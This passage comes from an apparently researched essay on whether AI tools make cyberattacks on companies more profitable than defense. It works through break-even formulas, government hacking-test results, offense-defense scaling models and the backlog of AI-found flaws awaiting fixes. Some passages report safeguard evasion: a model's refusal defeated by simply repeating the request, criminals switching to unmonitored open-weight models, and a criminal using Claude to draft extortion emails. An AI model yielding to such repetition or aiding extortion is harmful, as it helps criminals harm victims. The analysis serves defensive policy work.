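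The security company Irregular, which tests the hacking abilities of AI models, makes a similar case in *Offense at Scale*. Murphy and Stone argued that weak companies escaped attack because they weren't worth a skilled person's time. Irregular calls this protection attacker scarcity and argues that a model can weaken it without carrying out a whole attack. If the model handles the steps that used to require a specialist, such as working out how to exploit an unusual flaw, the same criminals can pursue more victims. The essay gives a reason to expect lower costs but has no dollar figures to show how much lower.

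### What an attempt costs

The best public cost figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, which published results in December 2026 from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute spent five months designing and building the network and deliberately planted no way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model had first beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company only in April.

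*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, at a median cost of $429.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent. Counting only computing costs, the break-even value for GPT-6.2 Astra would then be between $168 and about $215. These figures use the median cost per run instead of the average that the formula requires, so they will be too low if a few runs were much more expensive than the rest. The break-even value for the skilled person's attack in the earlier example was about a thousand times higher.

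Real attacks would cost more than this. No security team was watching the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. In the institute's test networks, the intruder also generally starts with some access, so the figures leave out most of the cost of getting in. The $168 covers only running the model, not the people who set up the attack or the servers they hide behind.

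Active defenders would lower p, but they would have to lower it a great deal to make an attack unprofitable. The break-even value would be $1,680 if they stopped nine attempts in ten, and $16,800 if they stopped 99 in 100, which is still far below $200,000. A detected attempt may also reveal the method, as the Golden Gate Institute noted.

The institute also ran the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. Criminals who use the public versions have to get past those safeguards or switch to another model, such as an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes tests by the institute in which open-weight models matched the best closed models of four months earlier at a fraction of the cost. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, but repeating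 the request got around the refusal. The institute warned that the four-month gap might not hold for the large advances that closed models made in the spring of 2026. If it does hold, criminals will have an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra in the first half of 2027.

Real products are harder than the institute's network. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports results on actual software and hardware, graded by difficulty.

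| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Break-even value, if an attempt costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | falls by 78% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | falls by half |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | falls by 56% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | no success at any price tested |

These rates are for finding and exploiting flaws, so they set an upper limit on p for an attack that depends on both steps. An attacker who must also make money from the access will succeed less often. The last row suggests that attacks on the best-defended products still require people, or at least more attempts than Irregular made. This gives most companies only limited protection, because an intruder can look for an easier product on the same network.

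### Turning access into money

A criminal who has broken in still has to turn that access into money. Herley's example is stolen bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so the thief needs a money mule, a person who receives the transfer and sends the money on in an irreversible form. A mule can handle one or two transfers before the bank notices, so the number of mules limits how much the thief can steal, however many passwords he has. Access to ordinary computers is worth little too. Criminals were paying $100 to $180 for a thousand infected machines, or at most 18 cents each.

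Extortion avoids part of this problem because the victim sends the money. Carlini and colleagues note that ransomware works on anyone who wants their data back, and that criminals can buy ready-made tools to run it. Payment in cryptocurrency also bypasses the banks that could reverse it. But somebody still has to persuade the victim to pay, convert the payment into usable money and avoid arrest. A gang may have too few people to collect from every company it has broken into.

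AI has begun to lower the cost of negotiating. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) describes one case, which Anthropic reported in August 2025. Anthropic said it had stopped a criminal who used Claude to decide which data to steal and how much to demand, and to write the extortion emails. Laundering is harder to automate because it depends on accounts and people outside the attacker's control. An attacker who uses an agent also still risks prison.

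To include these costs in the formula, let h be the fixed cost of collecting from one victim, and let f be the share of the payment that launderers keep. The expected profit becomes

p[(1 − f)G − h] − c,

and the break-even value becomes

(c/p + h) ÷ (1 − f).

When attempts are free, c is zero and the break-even value is h/(1 − f), which no improvement in hacking can lower. The table below uses invented values of $6,000 for h and 40 percent for f. The last column uses the same distribution of company sizes as before.

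| | c/p | Break-even value with collection costs | Companies worth attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person ($20,000, 10%) | $200,000 | $343,000 | 580 |
| Automated ($200, 2%) | $10,000 | $26,700 | 7,500 |
| Automated, a hundred times cheaper ($2, 2%) | $100 | $10,200 | 19,700 |
| Free attempts | $0 | $10,000 | 20,000 |

Automating the attack makes about 13 times as many companies worth attacking, so premise 3 still holds after counting the extra costs. Making the automated attack a hundred times cheaper would increase that number less than threefold, and further savings would add almost no targets. Halving h would do much more, because it would lower the floor to $5,000 and double the number of targets to 40,000. Once attempts are cheap, criminals gain more from an AI that negotiates well than from one that hacks even more cheaply. Nobody has published good estimates of h or f, so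 the real floor is unknown.

The risk of arrest may also grow with the number of attempts, since each one can leave evidence. If each attempt carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a prison sentence that the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid, that adds $10 to c. This raises c/p by $500 if 2 percent of attempts succeed, and by $10,000 if 0.1 percent do. Cheap attacks that rarely succeed are therefore less attractive than they would be if computing were the only cost, at least for criminals whom the police can reach.

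Competition also lowers the gain from an attack. If three gangs extort the same company, each may get a third of what the company would have paid a single gang. Florêncio and Herley cite a study in which 72 percent of machines infected with one unwanted program had at least one other infection. Herley adds that mass attacks push down the price of whatever they steal. If attackers steal twice as many passwords but can't find more money mules, each password is worth less. Some companies that would be worth attacking if only one gang had agents will therefore not be worth attacking once every gang has them.

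These limits don't apply in the same way to spies and saboteurs, who have what they want once they have access. Their break-even value stays close to c/p, and G is what the secret or the disruption is worth to whoever is paying.

Stolen money passes through banks and payment companies, which can reduce the return on every kind of attack at once. In Florêncio and Herley's formula, raising the chance of stopping a fraudulent payment from 90 to 99 percent cuts the attacker's takings to a tenth, whichever flaw the attacker used. They suggest this may be a better investment for a bank than helping customers avoid being hacked. Stopping fraudulent payments does not prevent losses when a victim chooses to pay a ransom.

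A company agent with access to payments can lower the cost of collecting, since an intruder who takes it over can have it send money directly instead of selling data or negotiating a ransom. The money still has to go to an account that somebody owns. Suppose an account costs a criminal $600 to set up and works for one day before the bank freezes it, and launderers keep 40 percent of the money. The thief then needs to collect $1,000 through each account to break even. If a retailer limits refunds made without approval to $500 a day, robbing only that retailer loses money even if the attempt is free. A thief could send refunds from a hundred retailers to the same account, but a bank should be able to spot such an account easily.

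## What happens when both sides get cheaper tools

Companies can buy the same AI tools as the criminals who attack them. Premise 4 is about which side's costs fall faster, but the balance may shift even if both sides' costs fall equally fast. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that equal growth on both sides can shift the balance toward attackers at first and toward defenders later.

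A contest success function, F(A, D), gives the success an attacker can expect when attackers invest A and defenders invest D. Investment can mean dollars or capability, such as the number of flaws a team could find in a year. Cheaper tools raise capability even when budgets stay the same.

Older definitions from the study of war treated the balance between attack and defense as a fixed ratio. Under that assumption, if $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defense, then $6 million must just beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop the assumption. They increase both investments in the same proportion and examine whether the attacker does better (offensive scaling) or worse (defensive scaling).

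A border wall shows why the ratio of the two sides' spending isn't enough to predict who gains. Half a wall does little good because an army can go around the end. If both sides double their spending, the defender can finish the wall, and the attacker's extra troops may not make up for that. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded.

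### One hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the idea to software flaws that attackers have found and defenders have not. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Each side finds each flaw with probability q, the two searches are independent, and defenders fix everything they find. Attackers then keep, on average,

100q(1 − q)

flaws. When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so more searching mostly gives attackers flaws that nobody fixes. When both search a lot, defenders have fixed most of what attackers find. The number peaks at 25, when each side finds half the flaws.

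If companies install only half the fixes, attackers keep 100q(1 − q/2) usable flaws on the average machine. The table also gives the cost asymmetry, assuming that expected loss is proportional to the number of usable flaws and that a dollar buys attackers and defenders the same amount of searching.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers keep, all fixes installed | Flaws attackers keep, half installed | Cost asymmetry, all installed | Cost asymmetry, half installed |
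|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | $9.00 | $19.00 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | $0.11 | $1.22 |

When attackers and defenders each find 10 percent of the flaws, defenders have missed nine in ten of the flaws that attackers find, while attackers have only one in ten of the flaws that defenders find. Defenders therefore have to find nine more flaws to offset each additional one that attackers find. When each side finds 90 percent, one more flaw found by defenders offsets nine more found by attackers.

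If defenders install only half the fixes, their later gain disappears, and the cost asymmetry never falls below one dollar, however hard both sides search. Defenders get the advantage only when they have found enough flaws and installed enough fixes to remove more than half of all flaws from the average machine.

If each hour of work finds the same fraction of the remaining flaws, finding 50 percent of all flaws takes about 6.6 times as much searching as finding 10 percent, and finding 90 percent takes about 22 times as much. With fixed budgets, attackers would go from 9 flaws to 25 if tools became 6.6 times cheaper, and would return to 9 only when tools were 22 times cheaper than at the start.

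Nine flaws may still be more than attackers need. If one is enough for a break-in, attackers are almost certain to have one when both sides find 90 percent of the flaws, and they still have a 63 percent chance of having one when both sides find 99 percent.

Irregular's success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra roughly indicate where AI is on this curve. If both sides found flaws at those rates, moving to the newer model would leave attackers with 23 of every 100 easy flaws instead of 12, and 24 of every 100 hard ones instead of 14. But success rates on test targets don't measure the share of a program's flaws that a long search would find, and defenders can search for longer.

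### When defenders can cover everything

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern in which attackers gain early and defenders gain later. Full defense of any one point must stop an attack there. With enough investment, defenders must be able to defend every point fully. Attackers must be able to get well ahead at one or more points before defenders reach that stage. The attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it fails at all of them.

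They think missile defense probably fails the second condition. Every interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. If both sides fire ten times as many missiles, ten times as many get through.

Prompt injection looks more like the missiles than like the 100 flaws, because there is no finite list of deceptive sentences to work through. Suppose a company's filter stops 99 percent of hostile messages. If attackers send 1,000 messages, 10 get through. If they send 10,000, 100 get through, even if the company buys ten times as much filtering of the same quality. Limits on the agent's permissions might bring that number down.

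### Do flaws run out?

The later gain for defenders depends on software having few enough flaws that they can find most of them. The security analyst Dan Geer asked whether flaws are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each fix removes a noticeable share of what attackers could use, but if they are dense, attackers can find another. In *Tipping the Scales*, an assessment for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, Withers (2025) considers flaws dense in most modern software. He expects more powerful tools to keep finding new ones for the foreseeable future unless companies change how they write software.

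In the dispute that Anderson and Moore summarize, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people go on finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. He also pointed out that publishing a fix tells attackers about the flaw. Let p be the chance that attackers would have found it themselves. Publication lowers the expected cost of attacks only if

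p × (cost of secret attacks + cost of attacks after publication) > cost of attacks after publication.

If secret attacks would cost $2 million and attacks after publication would cost $8 million, p must be above 80 percent. AI may make this problem worse. Withers writes that attackers typically need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, but the attacker in the PaperCut campaign had one working on a real target in under four hours.

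Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found that at least two people had independently discovered 14 of the 182 flaws (7.7 percent) that Microsoft credited to outside finders between 2002 and 2004. Microsoft seems to have patched most flaws in less than three months, which left little time for a second person to find them. If the same rate held for every three-month period, someone would rediscover about 62 percent of flaws within three years. These finders were reporting flaws, not exploiting them, so the rate for attackers could differ.

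Ozment traced 39 flaws in one version of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, to see whether flaws were running out. Two of the ten statistical models he reports for monthly counts fitted the data, and they implied that about 4 or 11 flaws remained. He warned that models without any depletion might fit as well. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter used more data on the same system and measured a decline that began later and was slower than he had estimated. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, and found that both became more secure.

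Reports can also fall because fewer people are looking for flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that for Mozilla's software, which includes Firefox, the number of people fixing flaws rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Ozment had no measure of how many people were searching OpenBSD for flaws. The evidence for depletion is best for old, carefully maintained code, and even there it is hard to separate depletion from changes in effort.

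### Two searches with the same tool

If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, the assumption that they search for flaws independently might no longer hold. Ozment lists similar tools as one reason people find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that more overlap between the flaws each side finds favors defenders.

A small case from 2026 suggests that attackers and defenders can find many of the same flaws. OpenAI's Codex Security tool searched dnsmasq, a widely used networking program, and independently identified the vulnerable code behind four of six flaws that a later release fixed. If a program has 100 flaws, each side finds 10, and defenders find two thirds of the ones attackers find, attackers are left with about 3. They would be left with about 9 if the two searches were independent. Six flaws in one program are far too few to give a reliable rate, though, and dnsmasq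 still had flaws left to find despite its wide use.

Lohn describes how much the attacker's chances depend on overlap between what the two sides' agents find. Suppose a defender's agent finds and blocks a million possible flaws and methods of attack, while a weaker attacker's agent finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from the same pool, the attacker needs just one that the defender missed. Even if the million were 99.9 percent of the pool, the attacker would have a 63 percent chance of finding one. But if the defender's agent finds everything the attacker's does, everything the attacker finds is already blocked.

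Withers considers it an open empirical question whether stronger models find every flaw that weaker ones find, and notes that human researchers sometimes find flaws that better researchers miss. If stronger models do, developers could protect companies by giving defenders each new model first. He suggests a phased release that starts with the most critical software. The head start would help only if defenders installed the fixes before attackers got the model.

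### New code

The model with 100 flaws also assumes that new code adds none. Suppose instead that new code adds 10 flaws a year, each side finds 10 percent of the existing flaws each year, and attackers can use only the flaws they find that year. The pool then stays at 100 because defenders fix 10 a year. Attackers have 9 usable flaws a year.

Now suppose that better tools raise both sides' share to 50 percent.

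| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws at the start of the year | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Flaws attackers can use | 9 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |

Attackers gain for about three years, while the backlog lasts, and then do worse than before. In the long run they have 10 × (1 − q) usable flaws, where 10 is the number of new flaws a year. That total falls as both sides search harder, but it rises in proportion to the number of new flaws. If AI-written code raised that number from 10 to 18 a year, attackers would again have 9 usable flaws, erasing the defenders' gain.

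Lohn expects AI to give companies more code to protect, and possibly more complex code. If a few models write most of it, the same mistake could appear in thousands of programs, as already happens when human programmers copy faulty examples. But developers can tell a model to vary its work, and AI can also rewrite old insecure code that nobody had time to fix. Lohn gives no rates for any of these effects, so we can't tell from them whether the 10 becomes 18 or 5.

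Human programmers' record of avoiding security flaws is not encouraging. Ozment and Schechter found that 62 percent of the flaws reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years were there at the start of that period, and later changes introduced the rest. Shi and colleagues conclude that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. Dana's mailing-list post *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2024) quotes a study of open-source projects, including Linux and Chromium, that found no evidence of significantly fewer new flaws over time. Withers notes that in 2007 the nonprofit MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" types of flaw, all well documented and easy to detect, and that most are still among the most dangerous today. Programmers have known how to avoid these flaws for years, so a model that reliably avoided them could considerably reduce the number of new flaws.

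### Arguments that depend on cost

Finding flaws is only part of security. Lohn collected eighteen arguments from the literature on cyber conflict, nine that defenders have an advantage and nine that attackers do, and asked how AI might change each one.

| For defenders | For attackers |
|---|---|
| They design the systems that attackers must enter | They need only one success |
| They can limit the damage in advance | They choose whom to attack |
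| They can watch their own networks | They choose when to attack |
| They can supply their own computing power | They choose their goals |
| Attackers must get past every defense | Targets are easy to find |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defenders must keep systems running |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk retaliation | Defenders repeat the same weaknesses |
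| Attacking is illegitimate | Defenders depend on shared components |

He concludes that AI will help attackers in some of these respects and defenders in others, so there is no single answer for the whole field. The arguments most relevant to premise 4 are about computing power, the number of defenders, bureaucracy and the consequences of failure.

A company can use its own computing power to run a large model and let it read everything. An intruder inside the network has to run a small model on the company's computers or send data out, and either can reveal the intrusion. For example, the company could scan a gigabyte of its own software for flaws, which an intruder would struggle to do unnoticed. The company loses this advantage with open-source software, because attackers can study it on their own computers.

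Withers worries about how much defenders will have to spend. An ordinary scanning program costs almost nothing to run on more code, but the best AI models cost money for every page they read and write, and they do better when they run for longer. Suppose a thorough search costs $100 per component. A company with 10,000 components would pay $1 million to check them all, while an attacker could pick 50 of them and pay $5,000. Withers reports that the price of a given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. At that rate, the same searches might cost the company $100,000 and the attacker $500 a year later. But the newest models still launch at high prices, so the company would have to pay the higher price again whenever it wanted the best search available.

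Defenders can split much of that bill, because thousands of other companies use the same software. If 1,000 companies share the cost of the $1 million search, each pays $1,000, which is less than the attacker's $5,000. Lohn points out that defenders share what they learn and are a large market for new tools, while attackers who share a method risk revealing it. Sharing helps least with the connections and permissions that a company sets up for its own agents, since nobody else has a reason to check them.

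Defenders may also have more room to improve. Lohn notes that small organizations can't afford skilled security staff, and suggests that expert-level AI could let them configure their systems as carefully as large companies do. Small organizations might then become harder targets than large companies because they have less to protect.

Failures harm attackers less than they harm defenders, so Withers thinks unreliable AI is more useful to attackers. Defenders must also pay to test a tool before using it, while attackers can use it untested, which lowers attackers' relative costs. More reliable models would reduce attackers' advantage.

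AI makes some work cheaper but doesn't remove bureaucracy such as approvals and meetings. Suppose an attack and the defense against it each cost $10,000, and AI can do part of the work at a hundredth of the price. If AI can do 90 percent of the attacker's work but only 40 percent of the defender's, because more of the defender's work is approvals and meetings, the attack now costs $1,090 and the defense $6,040. Companies can respond by letting software make more decisions, at some risk of costly mistakes. Attackers also have steps that stay expensive, such as laundering the money.

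Withers thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance. He writes more about the ways this could change because the consequences would be serious, though he says the evidence for them isn't necessarily stronger. One of them, an AI that could carry out an entire attack, has come closer since he called it speculative in September 2025. By December 2026, OpenAI's models were completing the AI Security Institute's undefended test network without human help.

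### Keeping attacks unprofitable

Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, ask when attacking stops being worthwhile. In their game, players choose whether to attack and whether to defend, and tend to copy others who do better. Attacking a defended target stops paying when the chance that the defense works is greater than

1 − (cost of an attack ÷ gain from a successful one).

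By the break-even formula, a defense must stop 90 percent of attacks on a $10,000 target to keep them from being profitable if each one costs $1,000. It must stop 99 percent if each costs $100, and 99.9 percent if each costs $10.

In simulations where each player met only four neighbors, groups of defenders formed and attacks died out under a much wider range of conditions than when any player could meet any other. Criminals on the internet can reach almost anyone, so the simulations without neighbors seem closer to the threat from outside a company. The four-neighbor simulations might describe traffic between a company's own systems, if the company restricts which ones can connect.

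The formula also implies that attacks need not become more profitable even if defense costs fall more slowly than attack costs. Suppose one layer of defense costs $50,000 and stops 90 percent of the attacks that reach it, and the layers fail independently. One layer is enough to keep a $1,000 attack from making a profit, and three layers do the same for a $10 attack. So when the attacker's cost falls by 99 percent, the defender's cost rises from $50,000 to $150,000. If the price of a layer also fell by two thirds, the defender would pay no more than before. Premise 4 would then be true, but attacking the company would be no more profitable. However, layers that share a model would often fail together, so they would not meet the assumption of independence.

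## Whether automated defense keeps up

Even after a company pays for a defense, a flaw in its software stays dangerous until somebody finds it, confirms that it is real, and writes, tests and installs a fix. Until then, the company relies on noticing intruders. AI has cut the cost of some of these steps much more than others, so premise 4 depends on the steps that are still slow.

### Finding flaws

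The search for flaws has sped up most. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, an academic test in which models look for flaws in software. Models found fewer than 20 percent of the flaws in the test at the start of 2025 and more than 85 percent in 2026.

Software makers gain most when they search for flaws before a release. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that human reviewers had missed. SQLite's programmers fixed it before the new version came out, so no customer had to install a patch.

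Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give defenders a head start with a stronger model. Selected companies and open-source projects could search important software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the general public. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. In October, Anthropic widened access and began offering free periodic scans to open-source projects that sign up, though these projects still need time to deal with the results.

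The head start may be short. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy from the Washington research group CSIS, reports that, according to most assessments, China will have similar models within slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. Others will then be able to find any flaws that defenders have found but not fixed.

AI can also help software projects expose less code to attackers. Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open-source projects for ways to do this, according to *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026). A project might remove a feature that hardly anyone uses, or stop outsiders from reaching it. Any flaws in that code then become harmless, even the ones nobody has found. This is especially useful if flaws are as dense as Withers believes, because developers would never finish fixing them one at a time. But someone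 still has to decide whether users can do without the feature.

### From 38,000 findings to a few hundred fixes

Anthropic itself also searches open-source software and publishes a running count of the results. The September figures below come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and most of the November ones come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Maintainers are the people who look after an open-source program, often as volunteers.

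| | Early September 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers | 2,096 | 5,087 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, concludes that the project is overwhelming maintainers with low-value findings.

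Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 217, or about 4 percent, had a recorded fix. This is a fairer measure than the fixed share of all findings, 0.6 percent, because maintainers can fix only what they know about and most findings had not been checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them.

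EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a higher count from the end of November, with 629 confirmed patches for the same 5,087 flaws, or about 12 percent. Since the number of reported flaws had not changed, some of the increase may come from a different way of counting fixes.

Both percentages probably understate how much defenders have gained. Maintainers had received more than half of the reports since early September, so many were still recent. The count also covers only open-source software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's analysis against Anthropic's figures and points out that the public record doesn't include fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws still exist.

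The backlog of unchecked findings is better evidence that one step, human review, is slow. Between August 26 and November 2, reviewers examined 1,368 candidate findings, about 20 a day, while the model produced new ones almost nine times as fast. At that pace, reviewers would need more than four years to get through the 31,590 candidates still waiting in November, even if the model found nothing else. Anthropic acknowledges that its human capacity to validate findings is the bottleneck.

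With more reviewers, the backlog would shift to flaws waiting to be fixed by maintainers. If 94 percent of the waiting candidates are real, the same rate as among those already reviewed, there are almost 30,000 flaws to fix. At one working day each, that is about 130 years of work for one person. Thousands of projects could share the work, but some have only one or two people.

AI can also do part of the work of finding and fixing flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest from the US defense research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, teams built systems that searched open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches without human help. *Cybersecurity AI* cites the contest as a demonstration of automated patching. A program can check whether a patch stops an exploit by running the exploit again. It's harder to check that the patch hasn't broken something users depend on, because the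 project's tests may not cover it. Maintainers therefore still have to read the change.

An organization can fix security problems faster when it owns the code and employs the programmers. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That number isn't directly comparable to the 629 open-source patches, because an "issue" might be a careless setting that takes a minute to correct. But it fits the optimists' argument that defenders benefit from access to their own code, records and machines. Owners can use AI to look for weaknesses, as attackers do, and also to fix them.

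### Reports that waste maintainers' time

Anthropic says maintainers used to receive mostly "slop" from language models and now receive high-quality reports. The 94 percent confirmation rate supports this, although VulnCheck questions how duplicates and withdrawn findings were counted.

Results from Anthropic's free scanning service are less encouraging. VulnCheck notes that the service leaves validation to the maintainers, and that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Some of the 19 may still describe real bugs that the maintainers didn't think an attacker could use. Results from a single project also can't establish a general error rate.

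If each report took two hours to check, curl's maintainers would have spent 68 hours on the 34 reports and accepted 15 flaws, or about four and a half hours per flaw. An expert would probably need much longer to find one by hand. If only one report in 20 were right, the maintainers would spend 40 hours per flaw and might do better to ignore the reports.

The rise in duplicates, from 2 to 1,654, may mean that other people had already reported those flaws, or that Anthropic's own model listed some flaws twice. In the first case, separate searches are finding many of the same flaws, and that overlap helps defenders when it includes the flaws attackers find.

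### When details become public

People who find a flaw usually tell the maintainers first and publish the details after a fixed period. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens that period from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and to 45 for all others. The 30-day limit takes effect in January 2027.

A shorter disclosure period makes sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws anyway. In Rescorla's inequality, better AI raises p, the chance that attackers would have found the flaw themselves, which strengthens the case for publishing. A deadline also gives maintainers a reason to hurry, and publication lets users protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the affected feature.

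The danger is that Anthropic publishes details of flaws that nobody has fixed. Suppose it reports 100 serious flaws to a group of projects that can fix two a day. The projects could fix all of them within 90 days, but 40 would still be open after 30 days. Only 4 to 12 percent of the flaws reported so far have a recorded fix, so maintainers would need to become much faster, or Anthropic would have to make many exceptions.

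### Installing the fix

Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it corrects, so customers have to install it before an exploit is ready. Murphy and Stone cite research from 2017 in which turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average. In the PaperCut campaign of 2026, it took under four hours. The cases differ because the PaperCut attacker worked from flaws already public. Still, a company that takes two weeks to install a fix has enough time if an exploit takes three weeks to build, but not if it takes four hours.

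| Exploit ready after | Company installs the fix after | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 14 days | none |
| 4 hours | 14 days | almost 14 days |
| 4 hours | 7 days | almost 7 days |
| 4 hours | 1 day | 20 hours |

The first company was safe with ordinary patching, but once exploits take four hours, even a company that patches twice as fast is exposed for most of a week. Murphy and Stone therefore argue that slow organizations will have to become faster than today's best defenders, or use software that withstands an attack on a single flaw.

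Finding more flaws also gives companies more patches to install. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026. Suppose a company's staff can test and install 40 patches a month, and the number arriving rises from 40 to 100. After six months, 360 patches are waiting. Better search tools have made the software safer for customers who install every patch, but attackers can now try 360 published flaws against this company.

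Companies can reduce the backlog by installing the most urgent patches first. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. A company that knew in advance which two they were could have left the other 440 for later. But companies often learn which flaws are urgent from attacks on others, and a four-hour exploit leaves little time for that warning. The number exploited may also be low because defenders fixed some flaws before attackers noticed them.

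### Organizations on the trailing edge

Murphy and Stone divide companies by how well they can respond. Leading-edge organizations, such as the largest technology companies, have well-staffed security teams and pay for new defenses before an attack forces them to. Trailing-edge organizations rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Many have postponed expensive replacements for years, and AI doesn't make those replacements much easier.

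This distinction limits what the model with 100 flaws can show. Defenders gain in the later part of that model because they invest as heavily as attackers. A company that doesn't respond faces better attacks without better defenses. Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge organizations to spend more eventually, but probably only after substantial losses, since companies tend to raise their security budgets sharply after a breach.

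Their evidence comes mostly from surveys. Besides the slow patching described earlier, these show that only 19 percent of British businesses had given staff any security training in the previous year. In a 2021 survey by the equipment maker Cisco, fewer than half of companies believed they were avoiding major incidents. The surveys show that many companies were badly prepared, but they predate the strongest models and so can't show how companies have reacted since. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still had the same complaint, warning in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left British organizations exposed to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses.

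Small companies get some protection from large ones. Apple updates the phones their employees carry, and Google secures the servers they rent. If suppliers run 30 of a company's 40 applications and AI helps them fix flaws within a day, those 30 become safer without any effort from the company. The other ten might include a stock system that a former employee wrote in 2009. If a flaw in that system takes two months to fix and an intruder who breaks into it can reach customer records, faster fixes elsewhere may not help much. Moving the stock system to a supplier would then protect the company more than a better AI tool would, though the move could take a year.

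Being on the leading edge does not guarantee security either. Murphy and Stone mention the 2023 theft of data from Microsoft, which a US government review blamed partly on the company's "inadequate" security culture.

### Defenders need approval

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. He argues this in a September 2026 NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, which starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones.

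Attackers want to know whether an exploit works or how to avoid detection, whereas defenders often know what to do but can't get it done. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, repeats some of Chismon's examples of what holds defenders up: finding money to replace an old server, persuading whoever runs a system to allow time for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break. An AI product can't solve any of these problems. Companies also have to weigh security against their other expenses, while attackers can concentrate on breaking in.

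Martin also reports the argument that AI works best when it can tell whether it has succeeded. An attacker can see whether an exploit ran, but a week without an intrusion may mean either that the defense worked or that nobody attacked. Another part of the argument is that defenders act on systems people are using, so a bad patch can cut employees off from the network. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

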